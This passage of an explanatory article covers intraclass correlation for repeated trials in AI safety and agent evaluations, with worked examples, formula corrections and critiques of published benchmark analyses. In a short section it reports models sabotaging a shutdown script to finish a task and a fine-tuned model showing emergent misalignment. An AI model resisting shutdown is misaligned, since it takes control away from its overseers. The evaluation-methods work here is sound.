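Prompts A and D add nothing to MSW because all their trials agree. Prompt B has one trial 0.8 from its average and four trials 0.2 from it, so its squared distances add up to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Prompt C also contributes 0.80. Dividing the total of 1.60 by 4 × 4 = 16 gives an MSW of 0.100.

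The divisors are 3 and 16, not 4 and 20, because the analyst computed the averages from the same data. Observations lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, and the smaller divisors compensate for this.

The ICC then follows from a formula that Shrout and Fleiss label ICC(1,1):

$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{\text{MSB} - \text{MSW}}{\text{MSB} + (T-1)\,\text{MSW}} = \frac{1.133 - 0.100}{1.133 + 4 \times 0.100} = \frac{1.033}{1.533} \approx 0.67$$

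The first 1 in the label stands for the one-way design. The second means the coefficient describes a single trial, not an average of several.

The factor T in MSB is easy to forget. The formula printed in *icc*, the manual entry for the ICC command in the statistics package Stata, omits it, although the results in the entry's worked examples are correct. The printed formula would give 0.20 for these four prompts.

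### Noise in the prompt averages

Using the variance of the four failure rates as the between-prompt variance makes the ICC slightly too high, because the rates differ partly by chance. That variance is 0.68 / 3 = 0.227, and the within-prompt variance is 0.100, which gives an ICC of 0.227 / 0.327, or 0.69.

A prompt's average over T trials is its true rate plus an error. The variance of that error is the within-prompt variance divided by T, as for any average of independent draws. The error has no connection with how the true rates differ, so the two variances add:

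$$\text{Var}(\bar y_i) = \sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{T}$$

The raw variance of the prompt averages estimates this whole sum. To get the between-prompt variance alone, the analyst subtracts MSW/T, which is 0.100 / 5 = 0.02 in the example. That leaves 0.207, so the ICC is again 0.207 / 0.307 = 0.67. The ICC(1,1) formula already includes this subtraction. *ICCDesign* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an R package, gives the expected values behind it. On average, MSW equals the within-prompt variance, and MSB equals the within-prompt variance plus T times the between-prompt variance. Therefore, (MSB − MSW) / T is an unbiased estimate of the between-prompt variance.

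Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same bias in estimates of how much models differ in ability. The variance of the estimated abilities exceeds the variance of the true abilities by the average squared standard error.

The correction is small here because the prompts differ so much. If all prompts had the same true failure rate, the true ICC would be 0, but the uncorrected calculation would give about 1/(T + 1), which is 0.17 with five trials per prompt and 0.33 with two. An evaluator could easily mistake this noise for a moderate difference between prompts.

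Mustahsan and colleagues tested agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. Their published formula uses the raw variance of the question averages without the correction, which probably explains why their ICCs fall steadily as the number of trials grows. The table shows their results for GPT-4o with web search on the 53 easiest questions. The last column shows what the uncorrected formula should give if the true ICC is 0.558, the corrected 64-trial result.

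| Trials per question | Reported ICC | Expected without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.638 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.602 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.581 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| 32 | 0.567 | 0.564 |
| 64 | 0.561 | 0.561 |

Mustahsan and colleagues correctly attribute the fall to regression to the mean, since estimates from few trials exaggerate the differences between questions. The size of this exaggeration is known, and subtracting MSW/T removes it on average. The correction lowers the two-trial figure from 0.648 to 0.573, close to the 64-trial result. The match is looser for the same agent on the 26 hardest questions, where the uncorrected formula predicts 0.48 at two trials and the reported value is 0.43. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. Much of that settling is probably due to the bias shrinking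 as trials are added.

Shrout and Fleiss describe the corrected estimate, ICC(1,1), as consistent but biased, meaning that it approaches the true value as the number of prompts grows but is off on average in small samples. The bias comes from taking a ratio of the two variance estimates, which are each unbiased. With four prompts, the uncertainty is much larger than the difference between 0.67 and 0.69, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

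### One trial or the average of five

An ICC of 0.67 describes how well one trial distinguishes the prompts. Evaluators usually work with the average of all the trials, which is more reliable. Averaging T trials leaves the between-prompt variance unchanged and divides the within-prompt variance by T. Writing ρ for the single-trial ICC and dividing everything by the total variance of one trial gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

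$$\text{ICC}(1,T) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}/T} = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/T} = \frac{T\rho}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

In the example, ICC(1,T) is 5 × 0.674 / (1 + 4 × 0.674) = 3.370 / 3.696, or about 0.91. Calculating it directly from the mean squares, as (MSB − MSW) / MSB = 1.033 / 1.133, gives the same answer. If someone ran another five trials of each prompt, the expected correlation between the old and new averages across prompts would be about 0.91.

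The denominator of the Spearman-Brown formula is the design effect. For estimating the failure rate of prompts in general, the five trials still provide only as much information as about 1.35 independent trials.

The formula can also be solved for the number of trials m that gives a target reliability R:

$$m = \frac{R(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-R)}$$

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the single-score ICC was 0.58 for the judge model GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for the judge model GPT-4.1-mini. To reach a reliability of 0.9, an evaluator would need to average seven scores from GPT-4o-mini or three from GPT-4.1-mini.

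Reports should state which coefficient they give, because the averaged one can be high even when single trials are very unreliable. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The researcher, M. A. Bayes, correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average of all 30 ratings, but drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. A safety report could be misleading in the same way if it gave the reliability of a 50-trial average when each user sees one answer. At a single-trial ICC of 0.1, the average of 50 trials has a reliability of 0.85. Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting both figures when the unit of analysis differs from the unit that the conclusion is about.

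The design effect formula uses the single-trial ICC. Using 0.91 by mistake would give 4.65 instead of 3.70 and overstate the loss of information.

### The Shrout and Fleiss forms

Statistical software usually offers several ICCs, and the choice can matter a great deal. Shrout and Fleiss illustrate this with six targets that four judges each scored. The judges ranked the targets similarly but used the scale very differently. The most generous gave an average score of 7.7 and the harshest gave 2.5. The same 24 numbers produce six coefficients:

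| Form | Who the judges are | One score | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,4), one-way | A different random set for each target | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,4), two-way random | The same judges for every target, sampled from a larger pool | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,4), two-way mixed | The same judges for every target, and the only ones of interest | 0.71 | 0.91 |

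The one-way form is low because it counts every difference between scores of the same target as within-target variance, including the gap between generous and harsh judges. A two-way analysis separates out that gap by calculating one mean square for the judges and another for the residual, which is the variation left after accounting for both targets and judges. In this data set, the within-target mean square is 6.26 and the residual mean square is 1.02.

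The two-way forms differ in how they treat a constant gap between judges' scores. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, meaning whether judges give the same scores, so it counts the gap as error. ICC(3,1) measures consistency, meaning whether judges score the targets in the same pattern, so it ignores the gap. In an example from the Stata manual, one rater scores three targets 2, 4 and 6, and another scores them 4, 6 and 8. Consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.67. If these were harmfulness scores from two model judges, and the evaluator flagged every answer that scored 6 or more, the first judge would flag one answer and the second would flag two, despite their perfect consistency.

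Shrout and Fleiss hold that consistency is sometimes an acceptable measure of rater reliability, whereas J. J. Bartko argued in the 1970s that it never is. If one judge does all the scoring and the researcher only wants to know how the scores correlate with something else, the judge's general harshness doesn't affect the correlation. The same seems true when one judge model ranks prompts by how harmful their answers are. But harshness does affect the share of answers scored above a fixed threshold, so an evaluator who reports that share needs absolute agreement.

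McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, extended the classification to ten versions by allowing both consistency and absolute agreement in each two-way design. According to the Stata manual, these need only six formulas, since treating the judges as random or fixed often changes the interpretation but not the arithmetic.

### Why trials call for the one-way form

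Most of these choices disappear when the columns of the table are repeated trials of each prompt under one condition. The third trial of prompt A does not correspond to the third trial of prompt B. No rater scores every prompt, so there is no rater effect to separate, and consistency has no meaning. The evaluator only has to choose between ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,T).

The other forms can change when the trials are reordered, even though the order has no meaning. In the original table, prompt B's one harmful answer came on its second trial and prompt C's one refusal on its third, which gives an ICC(3,1) of 0.69. If B's harmful answer had come on the third trial instead, ICC(3,1) would be 0.60 and ICC(2,1) would fall from 0.68 to 0.67, although B would still have one harmful answer. ICC(1,1) would stay the same because it doesn't use the trial numbers.

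Shrout and Fleiss thought it unlikely that anyone would use a two-way form on one-way data, since the necessary mean squares would not be available. But when trials are numbered, software can compute those mean squares by treating the trial number as a rater. *The Coin Flip Judge?* treats each of a judge's 50 repeated calls as a rater and reports ICC(2,1), on the grounds that the calls are interchangeable. That is a reason to use ICC(1,1) instead, but the mistake should make little difference to those results. When the trial number has no real effect, the mean squares for trials and for the residual estimate the same variance, and the two formulas give nearly the same value in a large table.

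A two-way form is appropriate when a column has the same meaning in every row. If four named judge models all label the same answers, one may be stricter than the others throughout. Fixed settings such as temperature can also have a common effect on all prompts. An evaluator who ran each prompt once at each of four temperatures and used the one-way form would count the effect of temperature as random variation within prompts. Treating each temperature as a separate condition, with several trials per prompt and its own one-way ICC, is usually simpler. The repeated trials can also reveal prompts that respond unusually to one temperature. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that with only one trial in each cell, such an interaction cannot be distinguished from chance.

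Random seeds normally behave like interchangeable trials, even though they look like fixed settings. Seed 3 may produce a refusal for one prompt and a harmful answer for another, with no general tendency towards either. Ignoring the date of a run is riskier. If an evaluator collects every prompt's first trial on Monday and every second trial on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, the columns are no longer interchangeable. The evaluator can quickly check for such a problem by comparing the columns' failure rates.

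The one-way form is harder to interpret if different people or models label different trials. *Intraclass Correlations in One-Factor Studies*, a chapter on rater reliability, explains that this design mixes differences between raters with differences between repetitions. A low ICC could then mean that the model's answers vary or that the labellers disagree. Using one labeller for every trial avoids this problem, but the result may depend on that labeller.

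### Yes-or-no outcomes

Shrout and Fleiss developed their forms for numerical ratings, and the usual model assumes that both sources of variation are normally distributed. Refusals and failures are scored as zeros and ones, which are far from normal. The estimate is still meaningful because splitting a variance into parts doesn't require a normal distribution, but the standard significance tests and confidence intervals do.

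For a prompt with failure rate p, the within-prompt variance is p(1 − p). It is greatest at a rate of 0.5 and zero for a prompt that always or never fails. MSW estimates the average of this quantity over prompts. If μ is the overall failure rate, the total variance of a single outcome is μ(1 − μ), so

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

If one trial of a randomly chosen prompt fails, the chance that another trial of that prompt fails is μ + ICC × (1 − μ), where μ is the overall failure rate. With a μ of 5% and an ICC of 0.67, one failure raises that chance from 5% to 69%.

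The analysis of variance was designed for continuous scores, so it applies to partial credit without change, although Mustahsan and colleagues suggest that their ICC analysis assumes right-or-wrong scores and would need reformulating. Scoring ordered categories such as refusal, partial answer and full answer as 0, 1 and 2 further assumes that the two steps are equal, but the step from a partial to a full set of instructions may matter much more. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an alternative in which each category covers a range of an underlying continuous scale, with boundaries estimated from the data.

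Two statistical models are designed for yes-or-no data. The beta-binomial model assumes that the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its ICC is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{1}{\alpha + \beta + 1}$$

This is on the same scale as ICC(1,1), because it is also the variance of the failure rates divided by μ(1 − μ). The model uses the count of failures for each prompt, so it can handle prompts with different numbers of trials, and it describes the whole distribution of failure rates as well as its variance. Fitting it to the four prompts by maximum likelihood gives α and β of about 0.41 and an ICC of 0.55. The beta distribution is then U-shaped, with most prompts' failure rates near 0 or 1. The estimates of 0.55 and 0.67 differ this much because four prompts are too few to estimate the ICC precisely, and the two methods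 would normally be much closer with a few hundred prompts.

The second is a logistic model with a random effect for each prompt. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and assumes that these vary normally between prompts with variance σ²ᵤ. Software often reports the ICC on this underlying scale, where the chance in a single outcome has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{latent}} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \pi^2/3}$$

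The latent ICC differs from ICC(1,1), and the relation between them depends on how common failures are. Suppose the log-odds of failure have a standard deviation of 2, which makes the latent ICC 0.55. If the average log-odds is 0, half of all trials fail and the ICC of the outcomes is 0.39. If the average log-odds is −4, about 7% of trials fail and the ICC of the outcomes is 0.25.

The latent version may be preferable for comparing how much prompts differ under two conditions with very different failure rates. It is wrong for the design effect, which concerns the average of the zeros and ones. In the second case, with ten trials per prompt, the correct design effect is about 3.3, but the latent ICC would give 5.9. Stanford AIMS Lab defines another version, an "idealized" reliability on the log-odds scale that leaves out the chance in single outcomes. A report that gives an ICC for refusals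 should therefore name the scale.

### Unequal numbers of trials

Timeouts and server errors often leave some prompts with fewer trials than others. Suppose prompt D lost three of its five trials and the remaining two were both harmful. The table now has 17 trials with seven harmful answers. MSB weights each prompt's squared distance by its number of trials, and MSW divides the total within-prompt sum of squares by the number of trials minus the number of prompts. The analyst then replaces T in the ICC(1,1) formula with an adjusted number of trials:

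$$T_0 = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(N - \frac{\sum_i T_i^2}{N}\right)$$

Here N is the total number of trials and Tᵢ is the number for prompt i. In the example, T₀ is (17 − 79/17) / 3, or 4.12, slightly below the plain average of 4.25. MSB is 0.839 and MSW is 1.60 / 13 = 0.123, so the ICC is 0.59. This calculation is equivalent to the method in *Intraclass Correlations in One-Factor Studies*, one of several valid methods for unequal counts.

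Stata's command instead drops every target that has fewer ratings than the target with the most. In the example, it would drop prompt D and return 0.52. If one prompt in a large test accidentally had a sixth trial, the command would drop all the prompts with five.

No formula can correct for trials that are missing for a reason related to the outcome. For example, a full set of harmful instructions usually takes longer to generate than a short refusal, so a time limit could remove more failures than refusals. A prompt with only one trial contributes to MSB but not to MSW. If every prompt has only one trial, MSW is undefined and the ICC can't be calculated.

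### Negative and undefined estimates

The estimated ICC can be negative, even though a true share of variance can't be. The estimate is negative when MSB is smaller than MSW, which means the prompt averages differ by less than we would expect from chance alone. If the four prompts had produced 2, 2, 3 and 3 harmful answers, MSB would be 0.067, MSW would be 0.300 and the ICC would be −0.18. The lowest possible value is −1/(T − 1), or −0.25 for five trials, and it occurs when every prompt produces the same mix of harmful and harmless answers.

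The Stata manual states that estimates cannot be negative in the one-way design, but its formula can produce negative ones. When the true ICC is 0, roughly half of all estimates will be negative, so a small negative estimate is normal and suggests an ICC near 0. But a clearly negative estimate from a large test may mean that the trials were not independent, for instance because someone asked the model for five contrasting answers in one reply.

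Many analysts replace a negative estimate with 0. That is sensible for a single figure if the report mentions it, but averaging truncated estimates over many conditions would bias the average upwards. The R package of Liu and colleagues reports negative estimates unchanged but cuts off its confidence intervals at 0, so a negative estimate falls outside its interval.

If the model refuses every prompt on every trial, MSB and MSW are both 0, so the ICC is undefined. Strong models may well produce this result on easy safety tests. It would be wrong to report the ICC as 1 because the model was perfectly consistent, or as 0 because the prompts didn't differ. An evaluator can instead report that there were no failures and give the numbers of prompts and trials.

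Tables with very few failures are almost as uninformative. If only one trial in the table fails, MSB and MSW are equal and the ICC is 0, regardless of the number of prompts and trials. A second failure in the four-prompt table changes the ICC to 0.25 if it occurs on the same prompt as the first, or to −0.07 if it occurs on a different prompt.

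## What does a high or low value say about a model?

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 2% of the time over the same 100 prompts. The first has a 2% chance of failing on each prompt, so its ICC is 0. The second always fails on two prompts and never fails on the other 98, so its ICC is 1. Reporting only the failure rate would make them look equally safe.

The two models differ for anyone who can try more than once. With the first model, a user can resend any harmful request until it works. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 18% after ten attempts and 87% after a hundred. With the second model, resending a refused request never helps, but anyone who finds one of the two weak prompts gets a harmful answer every time and can publish the prompt for others. The first model is worse if one harmful answer is enough to cause the damage, since every request eventually gets through.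 The second may be worse if the damage depends on the number of harmful answers, as when a spammer needs thousands and doesn't care which prompt produces them.

The two models also need different repairs. The second model's developer can look for what the two weak prompts have in common and train the model against it. Blocking only those exact prompts would do little, because they stand for perhaps 2% of all such prompts. The first model has no weak prompts to study, but resampling helps. If the system generates three answers and follows the majority, the failure rate falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the chance of at least one failure in a hundred attempts falls from 87% to 11%. Voting doesn't help the second model, because it fails all three times on its weak prompts. The vote also has to happen before any answer takes effect, so it is little use once an agent has taken an action such as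 deleting files.

One pass through the prompts can't distinguish the two models, since two failures in 100 would be an ordinary result for either. A second pass usually can, because the second model will fail on the same two prompts again, while the first will almost certainly fail on different ones, if it fails at all.

A third model refuses every prompt on every trial, which is the best possible result. Its ICC is undefined, as is the ICC of a model that complies with every request, so a ranking by ICC would have to leave out both the safest and the most dangerous models.

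### Consistent and erratic failures

The difference between the first two models also matters for theories of how AI systems go wrong. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary between attempts. We would expect consistent errors from a system that pursues the wrong goal, whereas erratic ones are more like industrial accidents. They measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance between attempts. Using knowledge tests, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples per question, they found that errors became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more erratic in some experiments and less so in others.

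Error-incoherence is closely related to the ICC. Hägele and colleagues calculated it in several ways, one of them based on squared error. On a refusal test the ideal score is 0 for every trial, so the average squared error of the zeros and ones is simply the failure rate μ. The within-prompt variance is the erratic part of that error, and dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\mu} = (1 - \text{ICC})(1 - \mu)$$

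When failures are rare, this is almost exactly 1 minus the ICC. It is 0.98 for the first model above and 0 for the second.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes more consistent. They re-analysed data from three families of open models on the hardest fifth of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In two families, the largest model had a higher error-incoherence than the smallest. But in all three, the largest model gave its most common answer to a question more often, and two of its answers to the same question were more likely to agree. The ratio rose in those two families because total error fell faster than the erratic part of it.

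They also invented an extreme case in which a model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum error-incoherence of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. The ICC avoids this oddity because it treats right and wrong answers symmetrically. It would be 0 for both models, since each model's accuracy is the same on every question. But 0 is hardly a better description, because both models give their usual answer eight times in nine.

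Graham and colleagues measured consistency more directly by asking models 175 questions 20 times each and having a judge model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Sixteen ordinary chat models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, a standard example of emergent misalignment, averaged about 2.4. When asked to describe itself 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities. A misalignment rate alone would not distinguish this model from one with one stable, harmful persona. The fine-tuned model also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so some of the inconsistency may be due to general damage.

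Ambiguous prompts can also cause erratic answers. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a task. Later researchers found that most of this resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. If a prompt has two reasonable readings, a model may follow one on some trials and the other on the rest, and the within-prompt variance will be high even if the model acts sensibly under each reading.

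### Agents on GAIA and FRAMES

The fullest case for reporting the ICC of language models comes from Mustahsan and colleagues at You.com. They ran agents on all three difficulty levels of GAIA (165 questions) and on 50 randomly chosen questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. Most agents answered each question 64 times, but one expensive research agent answered each only eight times. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong. Across the 64-trial results, the ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774.

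The tests date from October 2025 and cover models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the results are mainly useful for showing how the coefficient behaves.

Mustahsan and colleagues argue that accuracy from one run does not show whether an agent is dependable. This matters most when the agent is part of a larger system, because the other components rely on it to behave predictably. They propose using the ICC to choose between agents of similar accuracy. They also propose it as a target for development, since better prompts or tools might make an agent more consistent without changing its average score, and a leaderboard would not show this improvement.

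The tiebreaker works for agents with the same accuracy on the same questions, like the two hypothetical agents that both scored 73%. When accuracy differs, a higher ICC doesn't necessarily mean less variance within questions.

### Twice the ICC and twice the variance

The table gives the GAIA results for two agents with web search. The last two columns are not in the paper. The within-question variance follows from the published ICC and between-question variance, and doubling it gives the chance that two trials of the same question disagree.

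| GAIA level | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Within-question variance | Chance that two trials disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 11% |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 13% |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 19% |

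On Level 3, GPT-5 has twice the ICC of GPT-4o but also about twice the within-question variance. A user who asked the same hard question twice would get one right and one wrong answer 19% of the time from GPT-5 and 9% of the time from GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent, but GPT-4o's results varied less because it almost always failed.

GPT-5's ICC is higher because its success rate varied far more across the hard questions than GPT-4o's did. It could answer some of them reliably and others hardly ever, so its between-question variance was 0.160, against 0.019 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was more consistent by both measures on Level 1. Its ICC was also higher on Level 2, but there the two agents varied about equally across repeated attempts at the same question.

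Mustahsan and colleagues also call single-run results for GPT-4o on Level 3 essentially unreliable, because 70% of the variance is between trials. With 26 questions, the published variances imply that the standard deviation of the score between runs would be about 4 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 6 for GPT-5. Four points is a lot for an agent that scores 6.6%, so a single run measures GPT-4o's success rate poorly, though it would still be enough to show that GPT-4o does badly on these questions.

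One argument for the relative measure is that an agent that is right 6.6% of the time has little room to vary, so it seems odd to praise it for steadiness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore divides the variance in outcomes by the largest variance possible at the agent's accuracy, to separate consistency from capability. For right-or-wrong scores over a whole test, that maximum is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the accuracy, and the ICC is 1 minus the resulting fraction. The fraction was about 70% for GPT-4o and only 37% for GPT-5. It is a fair way to compare how well each agent separates questions it can answer from questions it can't, but it doesn't show a user how often an answer will change.

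### A falling coefficient and a narrow interval

As explained earlier, GPT-4o's ICC on Level 1 falls as trials are added mostly because the estimate lacks the usual correction for noise. GPT-5's results fit that explanation even better. Its published two-trial ICCs on the three levels are 0.797, 0.774 and 0.686. The correction lowers them to 0.774, 0.745 and 0.628, each within about 0.001 of the corrected 64-trial figure. So estimating GPT-5's ICC didn't require the 32 trials that Mustahsan and colleagues suggest for the hardest level. GPT-4o on Level 3 is the exception, as its corrected ICC rises from 0.20 at two trials to 0.30 at 64.

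A more serious problem is the paper's formula for the standard error of an agent's accuracy, which divides by the total number of trials:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{nT}}$$

GPT-5 scored 77.3% on FRAMES, with 50 questions and 64 trials of each. The formula gives a standard error of √(0.773 × 0.227 / 3,200), or about 0.7 percentage points. But the paper reports an interval from 68.9% to 85.8%, which implies a standard error of a little over 4 points. That interval matches a calculation from the 50 question averages, which is the right method for drawing conclusions about questions in general. Elsewhere the paper warns against pooling individual trials. The tables are therefore sound on this point, but a reader who copied the formula would commit pseudo-replication and report an interval about six times too narrow.

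### Does a better score need a higher ICC?

Mustahsan and colleagues also say that when a developer replaces one component with another, accuracy gains are "only trustworthy if ICC also improves". In their FRAMES results, GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy of the eight agents and the lowest ICC, 0.496. GPT-4o with search had an accuracy of 63.5% and an ICC of 0.735, so by this rule GPT-5's lead of almost 14 percentage points over GPT-4o would not be trustworthy.

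If "trustworthy" means that the lead is real, the ICC is the wrong measure. For those 50 questions, the published variances give the difference a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance in the sampling of answers can't explain the lead. Whether GPT-5 would also lead on other questions depends on how much the gap between the two agents' scores varies from question to question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing models on the same questions because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, so taking the difference removes much of the variation they share. A gain can hold up in this paired comparison whether the ICC rises, falls or stays the same.

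"Trustworthy" could also mean that the new agent behaves predictably. GPT-5 was less predictable on FRAMES, where two of its trials on the same question would disagree about 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o with search. This explains only about a third of the drop in the ICC. The rest comes from GPT-5's success rate varying less between questions, because it could answer most of them. Even within FRAMES, the ICC doesn't rank the agents by predictability. Qwen3-235B had a higher ICC (0.617) than GPT-5, but two of its trials would disagree 21% of the time.

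Insisting on a higher ICC can be harmful in safety work, because it would lead a developer to reject some repairs that make a model safer. For example, a model might always fail on ten of 100 prompts and have a 1% chance of failing on each of the others. Its failure rate is 10.9% and its ICC is 0.91. If the developer repairs the model so that it fails only 1% of the time on those ten prompts too, the failure rate drops to 1%, and the ICC drops to 0 because every prompt now has the same failure rate.

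Small differences in the ICC may reflect only sampling error. On a 50-question sample of GAIA, GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.745 at 59% accuracy and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 0.756 at 40%. Mustahsan and colleagues read this as a sign that better performance brings unpredictability. But with 50 questions and an ICC near 0.75, the usual approximation for normally distributed scores gives each coefficient a standard error of about 0.04, which is much larger than the 0.011 gap between them.

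### Similar prompts, low coefficient

An evaluator can change a model's ICC just by choosing different prompts. Suppose a test has 100 plainly worded requests, half with a failure rate of 10% and half with 30%. The between-prompt variance is 0.01, the within-prompt variance is 0.15 and the ICC is 0.06. If the evaluator adds 100 jailbreaks that work every time, the ICC rises to 0.69, although the model's failure rates on the original requests haven't changed.

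The same difficulty affects comparisons between benchmarks. Mustahsan and colleagues describe FRAMES as a cleaner evaluation than Level 3 of GAIA because its ICCs are much higher, for example 0.735 against 0.304 for GPT-4o with search. But this agent's within-question variance was also higher on FRAMES, at 0.063 against 0.044. Its ICC was higher there because FRAMES contains both questions it could answer and questions it couldn't.

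*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. In this benchmark, language models watch a hidden program play a game and try to reconstruct the program. The score is the distance between the moves of the original and the reconstruction, from 0 to 1. One model, Gemma 4 31B, attempted 15 target programs in each of five games, with five runs per target.

| Game | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation between targets | ICC |
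|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.85 |
| BattleSnake | 0.098 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| RoboCode | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.41 |
| RobotRumble | 0.179 | 0.118 | 0.19 |
| Halite | 0.206 | 0.104 | 0.07 |

BattleSnake scores varied more than twice as much between runs as RoboCode scores did, but BattleSnake's ICC is twice as high because its targets differed five times as much. The ICCs use a rescaled version of the score, so they don't follow exactly from the other two columns. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that a single run is enough to rank models on Poker and BattleSnake but not on RoboCode. However, their ICCs measure how well the runs separate targets, not how well they separate models. Based on the run-to-run figures, a model's average distance over 15 targets would shift by about 0.025 between runs in BattleSnake and only 0.01 in RoboCode. Whether either shift is small enough to rank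 models from a single run depends on how far apart the models are.

Safety scores are especially prone to this problem because most models do well on them. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), three human experts and four judge models rated replies to people seeking mental health support on a scale from 1 to 5. The ICC here measures how closely a judge's scores follow the same pattern as the experts' across the models that wrote the replies. It was between 0.85 and 0.95 for guidance, meaning useful next steps, but between 0.26 and 0.69 for safety. Badawi and colleagues suggest that the judges may lack the necessary expertise.

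That may be true, but the experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. With so little difference between models, even small disagreements will lower the coefficient. The judges' individual scores were closer to the experts' on safety, where the mean squared difference was about 0.5 for every judge, than on guidance, where it ranged from 0.9 to 1.5. But a judge that gave 5 to every reply would also come close to the experts' safety scores most of the time, so this closeness doesn't show that the judges can recognise unsafe replies. To test that, researchers would need a set that contains plenty of them.

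### Poor, moderate, good and excellent

Many papers describe ICC values in words. The most common scheme comes from *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016), written for clinical researchers. An ICC below 0.5 indicates poor reliability, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. Mustahsan and colleagues and Badawi and colleagues use these labels.

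Koo and Li are more careful than many who cite them. They say that there are "no standard values for acceptable reliability" and that a low ICC can result from subjects who are too similar. Their labels assume at least 30 varied subjects and, where possible, three raters. Mustahsan and colleagues also note that a value below 0.5 may mean either that an agent is inconsistent or that the tasks don't vary enough in difficulty. But when they discuss GPT-4o on Level 3, they consider only inconsistency.

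Koo and Li also recommend applying the labels to the confidence interval rather than the estimate. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 has an interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so the reliability is "good to excellent", although the estimate alone would be rated excellent. This rule makes a big difference in small studies. For GPT-4o as a judge of safety, Badawi and colleagues report an ICC of 0.48 with an interval from 0.12 to 0.86. The estimate alone would be rated poor, but the interval ranges from poor to good.

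Other papers use different cutoffs. *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*, a review of clinical guidelines, counts 0.60 to 0.74 as good and anything higher as excellent. By that scheme, GPT-5's ICCs on GAIA would be good on Level 3 (0.629) and excellent on Level 1 (0.774), while by Koo and Li's they would be moderate and good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses another set, in which 0.60 separates "poor to moderate" from "moderate to good".

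The labels also treat a high value as good, which suits clinics better than refusal tests. A doctor wants an instrument that separates patients and gives consistent readings for each one. On a refusal test, the model with two prompts that always break it would be labelled "excellent", and the fully repaired model in the earlier example would be labelled "poor". It is better to report the number and its interval without the adjective.

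### What to report beside it

Within-prompt variance is the most useful companion to the ICC, because it describes inconsistency without dividing by the spread of the prompts. For yes-or-no outcomes, readers can work it out approximately if a report gives the failure rate and the ICC:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{within}} \approx \mu(1-\mu)(1-\text{ICC})$$

For graded scores, readers can't work out from the ICC how much repeated scores vary, so the report has to state it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated scores for the same material had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, even though the ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77 might sound adequate. A single score therefore had a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, while the average gaps between the competing answers were only 0.19 to 0.36 points. Those figures are more useful than the ICC to anyone who wants to use one score to choose between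 two answers.

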